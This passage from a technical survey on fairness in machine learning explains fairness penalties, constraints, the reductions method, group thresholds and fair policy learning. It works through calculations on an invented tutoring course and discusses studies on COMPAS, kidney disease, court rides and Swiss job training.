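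The simplest penalty, $R=(\bar S_A-\bar S_B)^2$, compares the groups' mean scores and aims at equal flag rates. To aim at equal error rates instead, the designer averages only over people with the same true outcome. Bechavod and Ligett (2017), in *Penalizing Unfairness in Binary Classification*, do this with the raw score of a linear model, $\theta^\top x$, whose sign determines the decision. Their penalty for false positives uses the people who would not have the bad outcome ($F=0$):

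$$R_{FP}=\left|\frac{1}{n_{A,0}}\sum_{i\in A,\,F_i=0}\theta^\top x_i-\frac{1}{n_{B,0}}\sum_{i\in B,\,F_i=0}\theta^\top x_i\right|,$$

or the square of the same difference. The penalty for false negatives uses the people with $F=1$, and each penalty can have its own weight.

One test of this approach used 5,278 of the COMPAS records. Ordinary logistic regression predicted reoffending correctly for 67.2% of defendants, but its false positive rates for Black and white defendants differed by 20 percentage points and its false negative rates by 30. Adding squared penalties cut these gaps to 2 and 3 points, and accuracy fell only to 66.1%.

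Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, compare every member of one group with every member of the other:

$$R_{\text{individual}}=\frac{1}{n_An_B}\sum_{i\in A}\sum_{j\in B}d(y_i,y_j)\,(s_i-s_j)^2,$$

$$R_{\text{group}}=\left(\frac{1}{n_An_B}\sum_{i\in A}\sum_{j\in B}d(y_i,y_j)\,(s_i-s_j)\right)^2.$$

The weight $d$ is larger for pairs with similar true outcomes $y$. For a pass-or-fail outcome, it is 1 if the two outcomes match and 0 otherwise. Suppose four students would all fail, and the model gives the two in group A scores of 0.4 and 0.8 and the two in group B scores of 0.6 each. The group penalty is zero because the score differences between A and B students cancel. The individual penalty squares each difference before averaging, so it is 0.04. A hybrid version computes the group penalty separately for people who would pass and people who would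 fail, which brings it close to equalised odds.

A model that gives everybody the same score makes all three penalties zero, so a large enough $\lambda$ leads to a constant prediction. Berk and colleagues found on six datasets that individual fairness generally reduced accuracy more than group fairness did, but the size of the trade-off varied a lot between datasets.

The FAIRRET framework covers many criteria with one formula. Let $\gamma_g$ be the quantity that a criterion equalises, such as the mean score or the true positive rate, and let $\bar\gamma$ be its value for everyone. Each group's violation is

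$$v_g=\left|\frac{\gamma_g}{\bar\gamma}-1\right|.$$

In the invented course the mean scores are 0.5 and 0.6 and the overall mean is 0.54, so the violations are 0.074 for A and 0.111 for B. Dividing by $\bar\gamma$ means that a model can't reduce the penalty just by shrinking every score. With $K$ groups, the designer can penalise a smooth version of the largest violation:

$$R=\log\sum_g e^{v_g}-\log K.$$

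A second type of penalty, the projection penalty, is based on the distance between the model's scores and the closest set of scores that satisfies the criterion. In tests with small neural networks on four datasets, it gave better trade-offs than the violation penalty for equal flag rates and equal opportunity. For predictive parity, every method performed poorly, and the projection penalty usually made both fairness and accuracy worse. Precision is harder to equalise because its denominator, the number of people flagged, changes as the model changes.

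### Constraints and multipliers

A constraint sets a maximum disparity and leaves the trade-off with accuracy to the algorithm. *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that every penalised regression has a constrained one with the same solution, but that the user has to specify different things for each. A school needs a constraint if it has a rule that scores may differ by at most 5 points, but it can use a penalty if it can say how much accuracy it would give up to reduce the disparity by one point.

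The usual way to impose a constraint is with a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that adjusts during training. With a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the objective becomes

$$L(\theta)+\lambda\big(|\bar S_A-\bar S_B|-\varepsilon\big).$$

After each training step, the algorithm raises $\lambda$ if the gap exceeds $\varepsilon$ and lowers it if the gap is smaller, but never below zero. In the invented course, with a tolerance of 5 points, $\lambda$ settles at 0.024. This value is the rate at which the mean squared error falls as the tolerance loosens, so loosening it by one point, or 0.01, would lower the error by about 0.00024.

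#### The reductions method

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, use multipliers in a way that works with almost any kind of classifier. They turn one fair classification problem into a series of ordinary weighted ones:

1. Give each constraint a multiplier. For equal flag rates, the constraints say that no group's rate may be too far above or below the overall rate.
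2. Turn the multipliers into costs. A wrong flag costs 1 and so does a missed student. The multipliers then add a charge for flagging anyone in a group that the model flags too often, and a discount in the other group.
3. Train an ordinary classifier on those costs. Each student's label is whichever decision costs less, and her weight is the difference between the two costs.
4. Measure the new classifier's disparities and raise the multipliers on the constraints it violates most.
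5. Repeat until neither changing the classifiers nor changing the multipliers would make much difference. The final model is a mixture, which picks one of the trained classifiers at random for each decision.

Suppose that at some stage the fairness term adds 0.3 to the loss for flagging a student in B and subtracts 0.2 from the loss for flagging one in A. For a student in B with a risk $p$ of failing, the expected loss is $1-p+0.3$ if she is flagged and $p$ if she isn't, so flagging her gives the lower loss when $p$ exceeds 65%. In A the threshold is 40%. A classifier with each student's group as an input would apply these two thresholds directly, while one without it has to approximate them from the other characteristics.

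The method needs group membership only during training, which is its main advantage over setting group thresholds afterwards. It also guarantees that the constraints will roughly hold for new people, with a margin of error for each group that typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the group's size. It can't handle calibration or predictive parity, since those criteria depend on what the model predicts.

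Users who won't accept random decisions can instead try a grid of multipliers and keep the single best classifier, but the grid grows quickly. With four groups, it has three dimensions for equal flag rates and six for equalised odds, which Agarwal and colleagues consider too computationally demanding. Users should also check what the tolerance means. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on bias-mitigation methods, warns that two groups can differ by up to twice the chosen bound, because one can be above the overall rate while the other is below it.

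### Minimising the worst group's loss

Another approach has no penalty weight. At each step it reduces the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

$$\min_\theta\;\max\{L_A(\theta),\,L_B(\theta)\}.$$

Like the max-min criterion, worst-group training gives no credit for levelling down. However, its "worst" group is the one whose outcomes are hardest to predict, which may not be the one that is worst off. In the invented course, accurate predictions have a mean squared error of 0.25 in A and 0.24 in B. The error is higher in A because its students have a 50% chance of failing, which is the hardest chance to predict. Worst-group training would therefore concentrate on A, although B's students fail more often.

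### Layers that guarantee the constraint

Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026), in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, add a final layer to a neural network that moves each batch of raw scores $z$ to the nearest scores $p$ that meet the constraint:

$$\min_p\;\lVert p-z\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad|\bar p_A-\bar p_B|\le\varepsilon.$$

If a batch had the same mix of students as the invented course and the tolerance were 1 point, the layer would raise every score in A by 3.6 points and lower every score in B by 5.4. The layer is present during training, so the rest of the network can adapt to it. Its guarantee covers only mean scores, so the decision gap can remain here too. Each person's score also depends on who else is in the batch. For small batches, Troxell and colleagues offer an algorithm that lets individual batches exceed the limit but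 keeps the average gap within it over time.

In the experiments, the layer usually did better than training without constraints and then correcting the scores, though often not by much. On loan defaults, its AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) was about 1.5% higher on average. On photographs of faces, with five network designs and two tasks, it was nearly always more accurate. With one design, for example, its accuracy at detecting smiles was 91.8%, compared with 88.8%. It had the lowest loss on 22 to 27 of 32 synthetic datasets, depending on the batch sizes.

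Penalties did much worse. On the photographs, penalised models detected smiles with about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. On the synthetic data, some penalised models met the constraint in validation but violated it in testing, in several cases with gaps more than seven times the limit. But the image tests limited the gap in mean raw scores to 0.001 or less, which required enormous penalty weights. The image tests are good evidence against using penalties to enforce near-exact equality, but they provide little evidence about penalties with moderate weights.

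### Adjusting thresholds after training

The simplest alternative is to train the most accurate model available, without a fairness penalty, and then choose a separate threshold for each group so that the error rates match. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) compared this approach with five fairness methods, including both versions of the reductions method. They trained 11,000 models on six datasets, mostly American census data with tasks such as predicting income or employment.

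Cruz and Hardt argue that two mistakes made earlier comparisons unreliable. Researchers often compared threshold adjustment at exact equality with other methods at approximate equality, which is easier to achieve. They also compared methods built on models of different quality. To fix the second mistake, Cruz and Hardt "unprocess" each fairness-trained model by choosing the group thresholds that make it as accurate as possible with no fairness constraint. This shows how good the model's underlying scores are. They then take the model with the best scores and adjust its thresholds to reach each level of disparity.

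In every test, the adjusted thresholds matched or beat all the other models, within the margin of error. The randomised reductions method took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model it was built on. Training for fairness was sometimes useful, though, as a fairness method produced the model with the best underlying scores on three of the five census tasks.

Bechavod and Ligett give an example in which adjusting a model after training fails badly. Suppose group membership matches the outcome 90% of the time and one other characteristic matches it 80% of the time. The most accurate classifier uses only group membership. It is wrong 10% of the time and as unfair as possible, and the only way to make its decisions fair is to replace them with coin tosses. A classifier trained with a strong enough fairness penalty uses the other characteristic instead, is wrong 20% of the time and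 has equal error rates across groups.

The example depends on discarding the scores. If the two characteristics are independent given the outcome, as Bechavod and Ligett assume, the true probabilities of a positive outcome are:

| | Other characteristic positive | Other characteristic negative |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 97% | 69% |
| Group 0 | 31% | 3% |

Thresholds of 80% in group 1 and 20% in group 0 give exactly the same decisions as the penalised classifier, so anyone who plans to adjust thresholds later should keep the scores.

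Cruz and Hardt tested only tabular data and equal error rates. Troxell and colleagues tested images, but they constrained mean scores and didn't include group thresholds for error rates, so their results don't contradict Cruz and Hardt's. For tabular data, group thresholds are the best starting point if the institution knows each person's group when it decides and may use it. Otherwise, it needs a method that uses the group only in training, such as a penalty or the reductions method.

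### Several groups at once

Nakamoto and colleagues used penalties to predict which patients with chronic kidney disease would reach end-stage disease within the following year. Their records covered 67,901 high-risk American patients, of whom 2,817 did. The model did not use race or ethnicity as a predictor. Missing a patient does more harm than a false alarm here, so they penalised gaps in sensitivity (the true positive rate) between white patients and each of three other groups, with a separate weight for each group:

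$$L+\sum_g\lambda_g n_g\,\big(\text{TPR}_{\text{white}}-\text{TPR}_g\big).$$

During training, predicted probabilities were used in place of decisions. The weights were selected by random search with cross-validation, using a score that combines accuracy with the remaining gaps.

| Model | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Gap, Black patients | Gap, Hispanic non-white patients | Gap, Asian patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
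| No penalty | 95% | 38% | 6 | 8 | 15 |
| Penalty, gaps weighted by group size | 95% | 39% | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Penalty, largest gap counts (one version) | 95% | 32% | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Reductions, randomised, looser tolerance | 96% | 14% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reductions, grid search | 40% | 83% | 0 | 0 | 17 |

Weighting the gaps by group size removed two of them with no apparent downside but left most of the gap for Asian patients, who made up only 2% of the sample. Focusing on the largest gap helped Asian patients much more, but the model then found fewer of the patients who would become seriously ill.

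These gaps are uncertain. Only about 100 of the Asian patients reached end-stage disease, so sensitivity for this group alone has a standard error of about 4 points. The gaps in the first row are also hard to reconcile with another table in the study, where the unpenalised model identifies 38% of cases among both Black and white patients and 40% among Hispanic non-white patients.

The comparison with the reductions method may also be unfair. The penalised model flagged anyone with a predicted risk above 15%, whereas the standard reductions method treats a missed patient and a false alarm as equally bad. When only 4% of patients have the outcome, a model can be 96% accurate by flagging nobody, and the randomised version of the reductions method flagged almost nobody.

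The penalty also uses the signed gap, not its absolute value or square, so it keeps falling after the gap has closed. A large weight therefore rewards the model for reversing the disparity. Nakamoto and colleagues note that with extremely large weights, the best solution predicts a probability of 0 for every white patient and 1 for everyone in the other groups.

In the invented course, adding a penalty of $\lambda$ times B's mean score minus A's to the mean squared error closes the gap at $\lambda=0.048$, where everyone has a predicted risk of 54%. At twice that weight, the model predicts a 58% risk in A and 48% in B, reversing the original 10-point gap. A penalty on the absolute gap would still leave everyone at 54% at that weight. A signed penalty is convenient because it reduces to simple weights on individual patients, but its user has to check which group ends up with the higher score.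 The study's own fairness score counts only gaps that disadvantage the three groups, so only the accuracy part of the score guards against a reversal.

### Fairness that doesn't carry over to new data

A large neural network can fit its training data almost perfectly. Its error is then close to zero in every group, so a penalty on differences in error has almost nothing to work on. Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, trained a network to detect five conditions in chest X-rays, using several fairness methods. The table shows the average difference in AUC between men and women:

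| Training method | Training images | About 45,000 validation images | 234 test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Penalty on the gap in loss | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Penalty for equalised odds | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Penalty on unequal flag rates | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |
| Worst group's loss | 0.052 | 0.008 | 0.049 |

Cherepanova and colleagues conclude that penalties can make a network less fair on new data. The last column fits this, but 234 images are very few for comparing men and women on five conditions. On the much larger validation set, every gap is about one point or less and the methods barely differ. The table does show that a tiny gap in training reveals little, since the ordinary model had one too. Studies should report the gap in a large held-out sample, with its margin of error.

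Computing the penalty on held-out images during training did not reliably help either. *FIFA* (2022) modifies the training loss to make fairness generalize better when groups differ in size, and it can be combined with both versions of the reductions method.

A penalty can also reduce one problem while worsening another. The penalty on the gap in loss gave the smallest difference between men and women in the test images, but the differences between age groups grew. Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, found that penalising gaps in loss can make image classifiers easier to fool. The penalty moves the decision boundary closer to the average person, so a smaller change to the image can flip the prediction. Measuring the penalised gap doesn't reveal either problem, so finding them takes separate checks on other groups and on slightly altered inputs.

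### Noisy gaps in small batches

Neural networks usually train on small batches of data, and the gap in a batch is a noisy estimate of the real one. If scores have the same variance $\sigma^2$ in both groups, the expected squared gap in a batch is

$$(\text{true gap})^2+\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}\right).$$

With a standard deviation of 0.2 and a batch of 64 students from the invented course, the second term is 0.0026, which is as much as a real gap of 5 points would add. The model can reduce that term only by moving everyone's scores closer together, which makes the predictions less informative and no fairer. A penalty that stays much higher in the batches than over the whole dataset is a warning sign.

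Buyl and colleagues found on census data that their penalty was too high in small batches and came close to its full-data value at about 1,024 people. They used batches of 4,096 to be safe. Even that can be too few for a small group when the penalty covers only people with a rare outcome. In the kidney study's data, a random batch of 4,096 would contain about six Asian patients who later reached end-stage disease. Drawing a fixed number of people from each group for every batch helps, as long as each group has enough members.

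### Proxies for the protected attribute

Other characteristics can stand in for a protected attribute that the model leaves out, as Wan, Zha and colleagues (2021) note in *Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness*. Suppose the invented school's model sees only which side of town each student lives on, and that 80% of B and 20% of A live in the north. The most accurate predictions are a 57.3% risk of failing for northerners and 51.4% for southerners. The model doesn't see which group a student belongs to, but its mean score is 3.5 percentage points higher in B than in A.

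A penalty would narrow that gap by moving the two neighbourhoods' scores closer together. This would also change the predictions for A's students in the north and B's students in the south, although nothing about those students has changed. An analyst can look for proxies by testing how well the model's inputs predict group membership, and can see whom the penalty disadvantages by comparing each student's score with and without it. Both checks require the school to record the protected attribute, even if the model never uses it.

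## Adding a fairness term to the rule that assigns treatment

A penalty on a model's scores can leave its decisions unchanged, as at the school that still flagged all of group B after most of the score gap had gone. A school with estimates of how much tutoring helps each kind of student can instead put the fairness term in the rule that assigns tutoring places. The penalty then acts on who gets a tutor, and people can debate its weight in terms of how many passes they would give up to narrow the gap in tutoring rates by one percentage point.

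### From estimated effects to a rule

Without a fairness term, the simplest rule is to rank people by estimated CATE, as described earlier, or by effect per dollar if some people cost more to treat.

Policy learning skips the ranking. It searches a set of permitted rules for the one with the highest estimated benefit,

$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_i \pi(X_i)\,\hat\varphi_i ,$$

where $\pi(X_i)$ is 1 if the rule treats person $i$ and $\hat\varphi_i$ is her doubly robust score. The noise in individual scores largely averages out, because a rule covers many people.

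The permitted rules have to be fairly simple, because a rule complicated enough to single out individuals would pick the people with the highest scores, which mostly reflect luck. A common choice is a policy tree, which assigns treatment based on the answers to two or three yes-or-no questions about a person. Staff can read such a rule, and a school can exclude from the permitted set any rule that the law forbids.

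### A penalty on unequal spending

*Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) shows how a rule that only maximises benefit can favour one group by accident. Public defenders in Santa Clara County, California, represent people who can't afford a lawyer, and some of their clients miss court because they have no transport. Missing court can lead to arrest and jail. Suppose the office pays for rides at $5 a mile and ranks clients by effect per dollar. A client who lives 2 miles away and has a 20% chance of missing court would rank above one who lives 5 miles away and has a 40% chance.

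The county's Vietnamese residents tend to live farther from the courthouse than its white residents do. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used records from 22,283 cases to calculate that, with a budget of about $80,000, this ranking would result in spending $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client.

The dollar figures illustrate a mechanism and don't describe a real programme. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues had no data on how rides affect attendance, so they assumed that everyone who gets a ride attends court. Each client's "effect" is therefore their predicted risk of missing court, which can be a poor guide to the ride's actual effect.

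Their remedy is to write down what the office values, including equal spending, and maximise that:

$$U(\pi)=E[r(X,\pi(X),Y)]-\sum_g\lambda_g\,\Big|E[c\mid g]-E[c]\Big| .$$

The first term is the expected reward $r$, which can depend on the person, the treatment and the outcome. For example, an office might value a ride in itself, value attendance more, and give both extra weight for clients whom the police stop often, because those clients are more likely to end up in jail over a missed court date. The second term compares average spending $c$ on each group with average spending on everyone, and $\lambda_g$ is the penalty for a one-dollar difference.

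#### Turning it into a linear program

Computers can maximise a linear function under linear constraints very quickly, but an absolute value isn't linear. The standard trick is to replace each absolute value with a new variable $w$, called a slack variable, and require the disparity to lie between $-w$ and $w$. Because the objective penalises $w$, the solver makes it as small as the constraints allow, which is the absolute value of the disparity.

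For the invented course, let $v_1$ to $v_4$ be the shares of A's strong, A's weak, B's strong and B's weak responders who get a tutor. Each place costs the same, so equal spending means equal tutoring rates. With two groups and the same weight on each, the two deviations from the average add up to the gap between the groups, so one slack variable is enough:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & 600v_1+400v_2+125v_3+175v_4-\lambda w\\
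\text{subject to}\quad & 2{,}000v_1+4{,}000v_2+500v_3+3{,}500v_4\le 2{,}000,\\
& -w\;\le\;\frac{2{,}000v_1+4{,}000v_2}{6{,}000}-\frac{500v_3+3{,}500v_4}{4{,}000}\;\le\; w,\\
& 0\le v_1,v_2,v_3,v_4\le 1 .
\end{aligned}
$$

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues solved randomly generated problems with 1,000 types of people, 10 groups and 5 treatments in one or two seconds each. A squared penalty is also possible but harder to compute. The researchers also prove that the problem is intractable for arbitrary preferences.

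### What each weight buys

$\lambda$ is the number of passes the school would give up to remove a gap of 100 percentage points in tutoring rates, so $\lambda=120$ means it would give up 1.2 passes to narrow the gap by one point.

While A has the higher tutoring rate, the penalty works like a handicap. Each place in A widens the gap by 1/6,000 and each place in B narrows it by 1/4,000, so the solver subtracts $\lambda/6{,}000$ from the effect on every student in A and adds $\lambda/4{,}000$ to the effect on every student in B:

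| $\lambda$ | A, strong | A, weak | B, strong | B, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 240 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| 600 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The rule ranks B's strong responders above A's strong responders once $\lambda$ exceeds 120. B's weak responders rank level with A's strong responders at $\lambda=600$, and above that value they replace them until the two rates are equal. The rule stops there because giving B more places would open a gap in the other direction.

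| $\lambda$ | Places for A and B | Gap in tutoring rates | Extra passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 120 | 2,000 and 0 | 33.3 points | 600 |
| 120 to 600 | 1,500 and 500 | 12.5 points | 575 |
| Above 600 | 1,200 and 800 | 0 | 500 |

Closing the first 20.8 points of the gap loses 25 passes, or 4% of the benefit. Closing the last 12.5 points loses another 75. A school that looked only at the two ends of this table might reject parity because it loses 100 passes, without noticing that it could close most of the gap while losing only 25.

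The path has only three steps because the course has only four types of student. If effects varied smoothly, the places would shift gradually as the weight changed. In general, it helps to compute the whole path before choosing a weight, because a school that tried only weights of 200, 300 and 400 would get the same allocation each time and might think the penalty wasn't working.

A fairness criterion also implies a rate for trading total benefit against equality between groups, whether or not anyone has agreed to that rate. Reaching the same share of those who would benefit in each group takes about 570 places for B. By then, each extra place for B goes to a weak responder, so the school gives up 6 passes for each point by which it narrows the tutoring gap.

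### Asking people for the weight

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest asking people which results they prefer and inferring the weight from their answers. They surveyed 136 Americans, whom a polling platform selected to match the census on sex, age and ethnicity. The survey described a place with equal numbers of Black and white residents, where rides to court cost more for Black residents because they live farther away. Respondents then saw a chart of the options and chose how to divide the rides.

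The vast majority would accept fewer court appearances to give Black clients more rides. Democrats and Republicans both gave Black clients about half the rides on average, but people within each party disagreed widely.

For the invented course, the method would offer people the three policies in the table. Someone who picks the middle one has a $\lambda$ between 120 and 600. Asking whether they would give up 40 passes to close the remaining 12.5 points can narrow that range. If they say yes, their $\lambda$ is above 320.

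Using a survey to set $\lambda$ has problems. Some respondents wanted to give Black clients more than half of the rides, and no value of $\lambda$ can express that, because the term penalizes any departure from parity. Their preference requires a different target, which the linear program can accommodate. When respondents disagree, the average is also a weight that few of them hold. And it isn't obvious that the general public should set the weight, rather than the clients, the taxpayers who fund the rides or elected officials. Still, a survey like this makes the tradeoff public, whereas a developer who picks $\lambda$ by trial and error makes the same choice privately.

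### When the rule has to be learned from scratch

New programmes have no data on what the treatment does. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues derive a bound on how large a randomised trial needs to be for the resulting rule to perform nearly as well as the best one. In the simplest cases, halving the permitted gap in performance takes about four times as many people. The bound is the same with and without the fairness term, because the office can calculate how much a rule spends on each group without knowing whether rides work. A penalty on outcomes lacks this advantage because it requires an estimate of the effect in every group.

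They also simulated adaptive experiments, which send more people to the treatments that seem to be working. The two main adaptive methods lost fewer appearances during the experiment than a conventional trial did, and produced better rules. With an average budget of $5 per person and no penalty, the adaptive methods spent between $2.19 and $3.36 less than that on the average Vietnamese client. A penalty weight of 0.004, which treats a one-dollar difference as equal to four appearances per 1,000 clients, cut the shortfall to between $1.21 and $2.21.

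### Penalising the gap in outcomes

The school might care more about the gap in pass rates than about who gets a tutor. If it penalises that gap instead, B's strong responders get their places once the weight exceeds about 444, or 4.4 passes per percentage point. Above a weight of 4,000, all 2,000 places go to B.

This penalty is dangerous when places are unlimited. Suppose the school can give everyone the AI tutor. Each extra pass in A adds one pass to the total but widens the gap by 1/6,000. If the penalty's weight is above 6,000, each extra pass in A lowers the objective, so the objective is highest when the school levels down by withholding the free tutor from everyone in A. A penalty on the gap in tutoring rates would not cause this, because the rates are equal when everyone gets the tutor.

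### A penalty, a limit, or the least unfair efficient policy

With a hard constraint, the school sets the largest gap it will tolerate. A limit of 5 points on the gap in tutoring rates gives 680 places to B and adds 530 passes. The penalty would produce this result only by coincidence, at $\lambda=600$. The solver also reports how many passes the school gives up for each point it tightens the limit, which is again 6, and the school should check this figure before committing to the limit. Unlike a penalty, which always gives an answer, a limit may be impossible to meet. The smallest gap in pass rates that 2,000 places allow is 5 points, so no policy could meet a limit of 4.

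Viviano and Bradic (2020), in *Fair Policy Targeting*, propose a third design. They first discard every policy that leaves one group worse off than it needs to be without helping the other. What remains is the Pareto frontier of group welfare, which they find by maximising

$$\alpha W_B(\pi)+(1-\alpha)W_A(\pi)$$

for each $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, where $W_g$ is the average gain per member of group $g$. From these policies they choose the least unfair, by whatever measure the decision-maker prefers. If the law requires a fairness constraint, they apply it before drawing the frontier.

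This design can't withhold a free AI tutor, because giving everyone the tutor is the only policy on the frontier. With 2,000 places, however, the frontier runs all the way from "every place for A" to "every place for B", and the choice of measure decides everything:

| Design | What the school specifies | Places for A and B | Extra passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 3 passes per point of the gap in tutoring rates | 1,500 and 500 | 575 |
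| Constraint | A gap in tutoring rates of at most 5 points | 1,320 and 680 | 530 |
| Least unfair on the frontier | Equal tutoring rates | 1,200 and 800 | 500 |
| Least unfair on the frontier | Equal gains in pass rates | 800 and 1,200 | 400 |
| Least unfair on the frontier | Smallest gap in pass rates | 0 and 2,000 | 200 |

Viviano and Bradic's procedure still sets a weight for each group, although they see it as an advantage that nobody has to defend one in public. When the school chooses equal tutoring rates from the frontier, the last places it moves go from students in A who gain 0.30 to students in B who gain 0.05, so it treats a pass in B as worth six in A. The design also can't cap A's loss, because it will give up any amount of A's benefit for the slightest reduction in unfairness, as long as B gains something.

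Their own application shows this with data on 335 applicants to a North American entrepreneurship programme, 26% of them women, and a limit of 150 places. In one version, an estimated 37.6% of women and 27.2% of men would work in their start-up afterwards under the rule that maximised the total gain. The policy on the frontier with the most equal treatment rates raised the women's figure to 43.3% and lowered the men's to 20.8%. It corresponds to a weight of 0.92 on women's average gain and reduced the overall share from about 30% to 27%. With a different set of characteristics, the two rules gave identical results. The data included fewer than 90 women, so all these figures are rough.

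The same application supports their objection to hard constraints. A rule that ignored sex and had to benefit women at least as much as men gave 33.1% for women and 26.5% for men, which is worse for both than the rule with no constraint. This is a small practical example of Nilforoshan and colleagues' Pareto-dominance theorem.

Bian and colleagues point out that weighted sums can also miss some rules entirely, even when no other rule is better for both groups. Suppose a school can choose among only three rules, which raise the two groups' pass rates by 10 and 0 points, 0 and 10 points, or 4 and 4 points. No weights would select the third rule, because one of the other two always has a weighted average of at least 5. Bian and colleagues instead minimise the largest weighted shortfall from the best possible score on each goal, which here is each group's gain. With equal weights, the third rule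 is chosen because it falls short by 6 points on each goal, while each of the others falls short by 10 on one. The problem disappears if the school can toss a coin between the first two rules, because each group then gains 5 points on average.

### Changing the inputs: the Swiss job-training study

Bearth and colleagues change the information the rule uses and keep the objective the same. They replace each person's age, earnings and education with that person's rank within their own group. A foreign woman who earned more than 30% of foreign women then has the same earnings rank as a Swiss man who earned more than 30% of Swiss men. Finally, they translate the rule's thresholds back into francs and years so that officials can read them. Each group ends up with its own thresholds, which may be a legal problem.

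The test used records of 64,262 people who were unemployed in Switzerland in 2003. The outcome is the number of months in work over the 31 months after a programme began. The table reports fairness as Cramér's V, which is 0 if the programme people get is unrelated to their sex and nationality and 1 if the association is as strong as possible.

| Rule | Months in work | Association with sex and nationality |
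|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers' actual choices | 14.53 | 0.065 |
| Computer course for everyone | 17.87 | 0 |
| Policy tree that uses sex and nationality | 17.91 | 0.459 |
| Policy tree without them | 17.88 | 0.266 |
| Policy tree with adjusted inputs and adjusted estimates | 17.88 | 0.077 |
| Best predicted programme for each person | 18.17 | 0.097 |
| The same, with adjusted estimates | 18.15 | 0.028 |

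The adjustment cut the association from 0.266 to 0.077, and average employment stayed the same to two decimal places. But about 5% of people lost work and about 5% gained it, typically one or two months. Both groups were older and poorer than the people whom the change didn't affect, so the adjustment mainly moved benefits among people who already had weak job prospects.

Fairness made outcomes only slightly worse here because targeting had little benefit to begin with. As the second row shows, giving everyone a computer course is perfectly equal and does almost as well as any of the trees. The best tree beats it by 0.04 months, or about a day. These results therefore don't show that the loss from fairness is small in general.

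The last two rows are a better test, because choosing the best predicted programme for each person gains 0.30 months over the single course. Adjusting the estimates reduced that gain by 0.02 months, or about 7%. The loss is still small, but such a rule would be hard to explain to a jobseeker.

Bearth and colleagues also set no limit on the number of places. Every rule they tested gives everybody a programme, although about a quarter of people actually got one. When places are limited, as in the invented course, giving one person a place means refusing another, and equal access can reduce the total benefit far more. The missing limit also makes the comparison with caseworkers unfair, since caseworkers had to work within a budget.

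Adjusting each characteristic separately also leaves some information about group membership, because a combination of age and earnings can still reveal it. The remaining association of 0.077 is small but statistically significant, and slightly larger than the association in the caseworkers' assignments. In two further analyses of later employment, the association was close to zero for the adjusted trees. In the same analyses, leaving sex and nationality out of an unadjusted tree made its assignments less equal than including them, presumably because the other characteristics acted as proxies.

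#### Trees that avoid separating the groups

Bias-eliminating adapted trees, a method by Eva Ascarza and Ayelet Israeli, add the penalty to a causal forest. An ordinary causal forest chooses splits that separate people with different treatment effects. Their version penalizes splits that also separate the protected groups.

In the invented course, the most useful split is between strong and weak responders. This split also separates the groups, since B makes up 20% of the strong responders and 47% of the weak ones. If the penalty were heavy enough to rule it out, the school could no longer tell who would benefit and would have to draw lots, which would equalize tutoring rates but add only 260 passes. Ranking students within each group also equalizes the rates, and it adds 500 passes. Achieving parity by hiding information from a rule can therefore produce far less benefit than using the information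 separately in each group, though the second method requires the school to know each student's group when it allocates places.

### Offers that people may refuse

A school can offer tutoring but usually can't force anyone to turn up. Zhou (2023), in *Mind the Gap*, studies rules for offers, reminders and recommendations of this kind. If an offer works only by getting people to take the treatment, its expected benefit is

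$$s(x)=\kappa(x)\,\tau(x),$$

where $\kappa$ is how much the offer raises the chance that someone takes the treatment and $\tau$ is the effect of the treatment itself. Zhou's penalty is on the gap in take-up, since equal offers don't guarantee equal use:

$$\max_\pi\; E[Y(\pi)]-\lambda\,\big|E[T(\pi)\mid A]-E[T(\pi)\mid B]\big| ,$$

with a limit on the number of offers. $T$ is 1 for people who take the treatment.

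Suppose the school can make 2,000 offers, and 90% of students in A accept but only 60% in B do:

| Offers to A and B | Students who get a tutor, A and B | Extra passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 and 0 | 30% and 0% | 540 |
| 1,200 and 800 (equal offers) | 18% and 12% | 408 |
| 1,000 and 1,000 (equal take-up) | 15% and 15% | 360 |
| 1,200 and 800, if 90% of B accepted | 18% and 18% | 450 |

The last row is fairer than equal offers and has a better total. So before adding a fairness term, the school should find out why students in B say no. If the sessions clash with the last bus home, rescheduling them would help more than any value of $\lambda$.

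Zhou makes the same argument with data from a trial in San Francisco. People who receive food benefits there must complete an interview every year or lose them, and the trial sent some of them a text message about it. A rule that picked the people with the highest $s(x)$ would select white and nonwhite people who stood to gain about equally from the interview, but the nonwhite people would be less likely to respond to the text. Recipients who would gain most also tended to respond most, but this link was weaker among nonwhite recipients (a rank correlation of 0.45) than among white recipients (0.68). Zhou suggests language barriers as a possible reason.

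The split between the two causes assumes that people with the same records are otherwise comparable, whether or not they completed the interview. This is a strong assumption because the trial randomised the texts and not the interviews. If organised people are more likely both to complete the interview and to keep their benefits for other reasons, the estimated gain from the interview is too large.

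Zhou also applied the method to recommendations for supervised release before trial, where a judge can ignore the algorithm. Small changes to a simple scorecard could more than halve the disparity in supervision with little loss of value.

#### Uplift models

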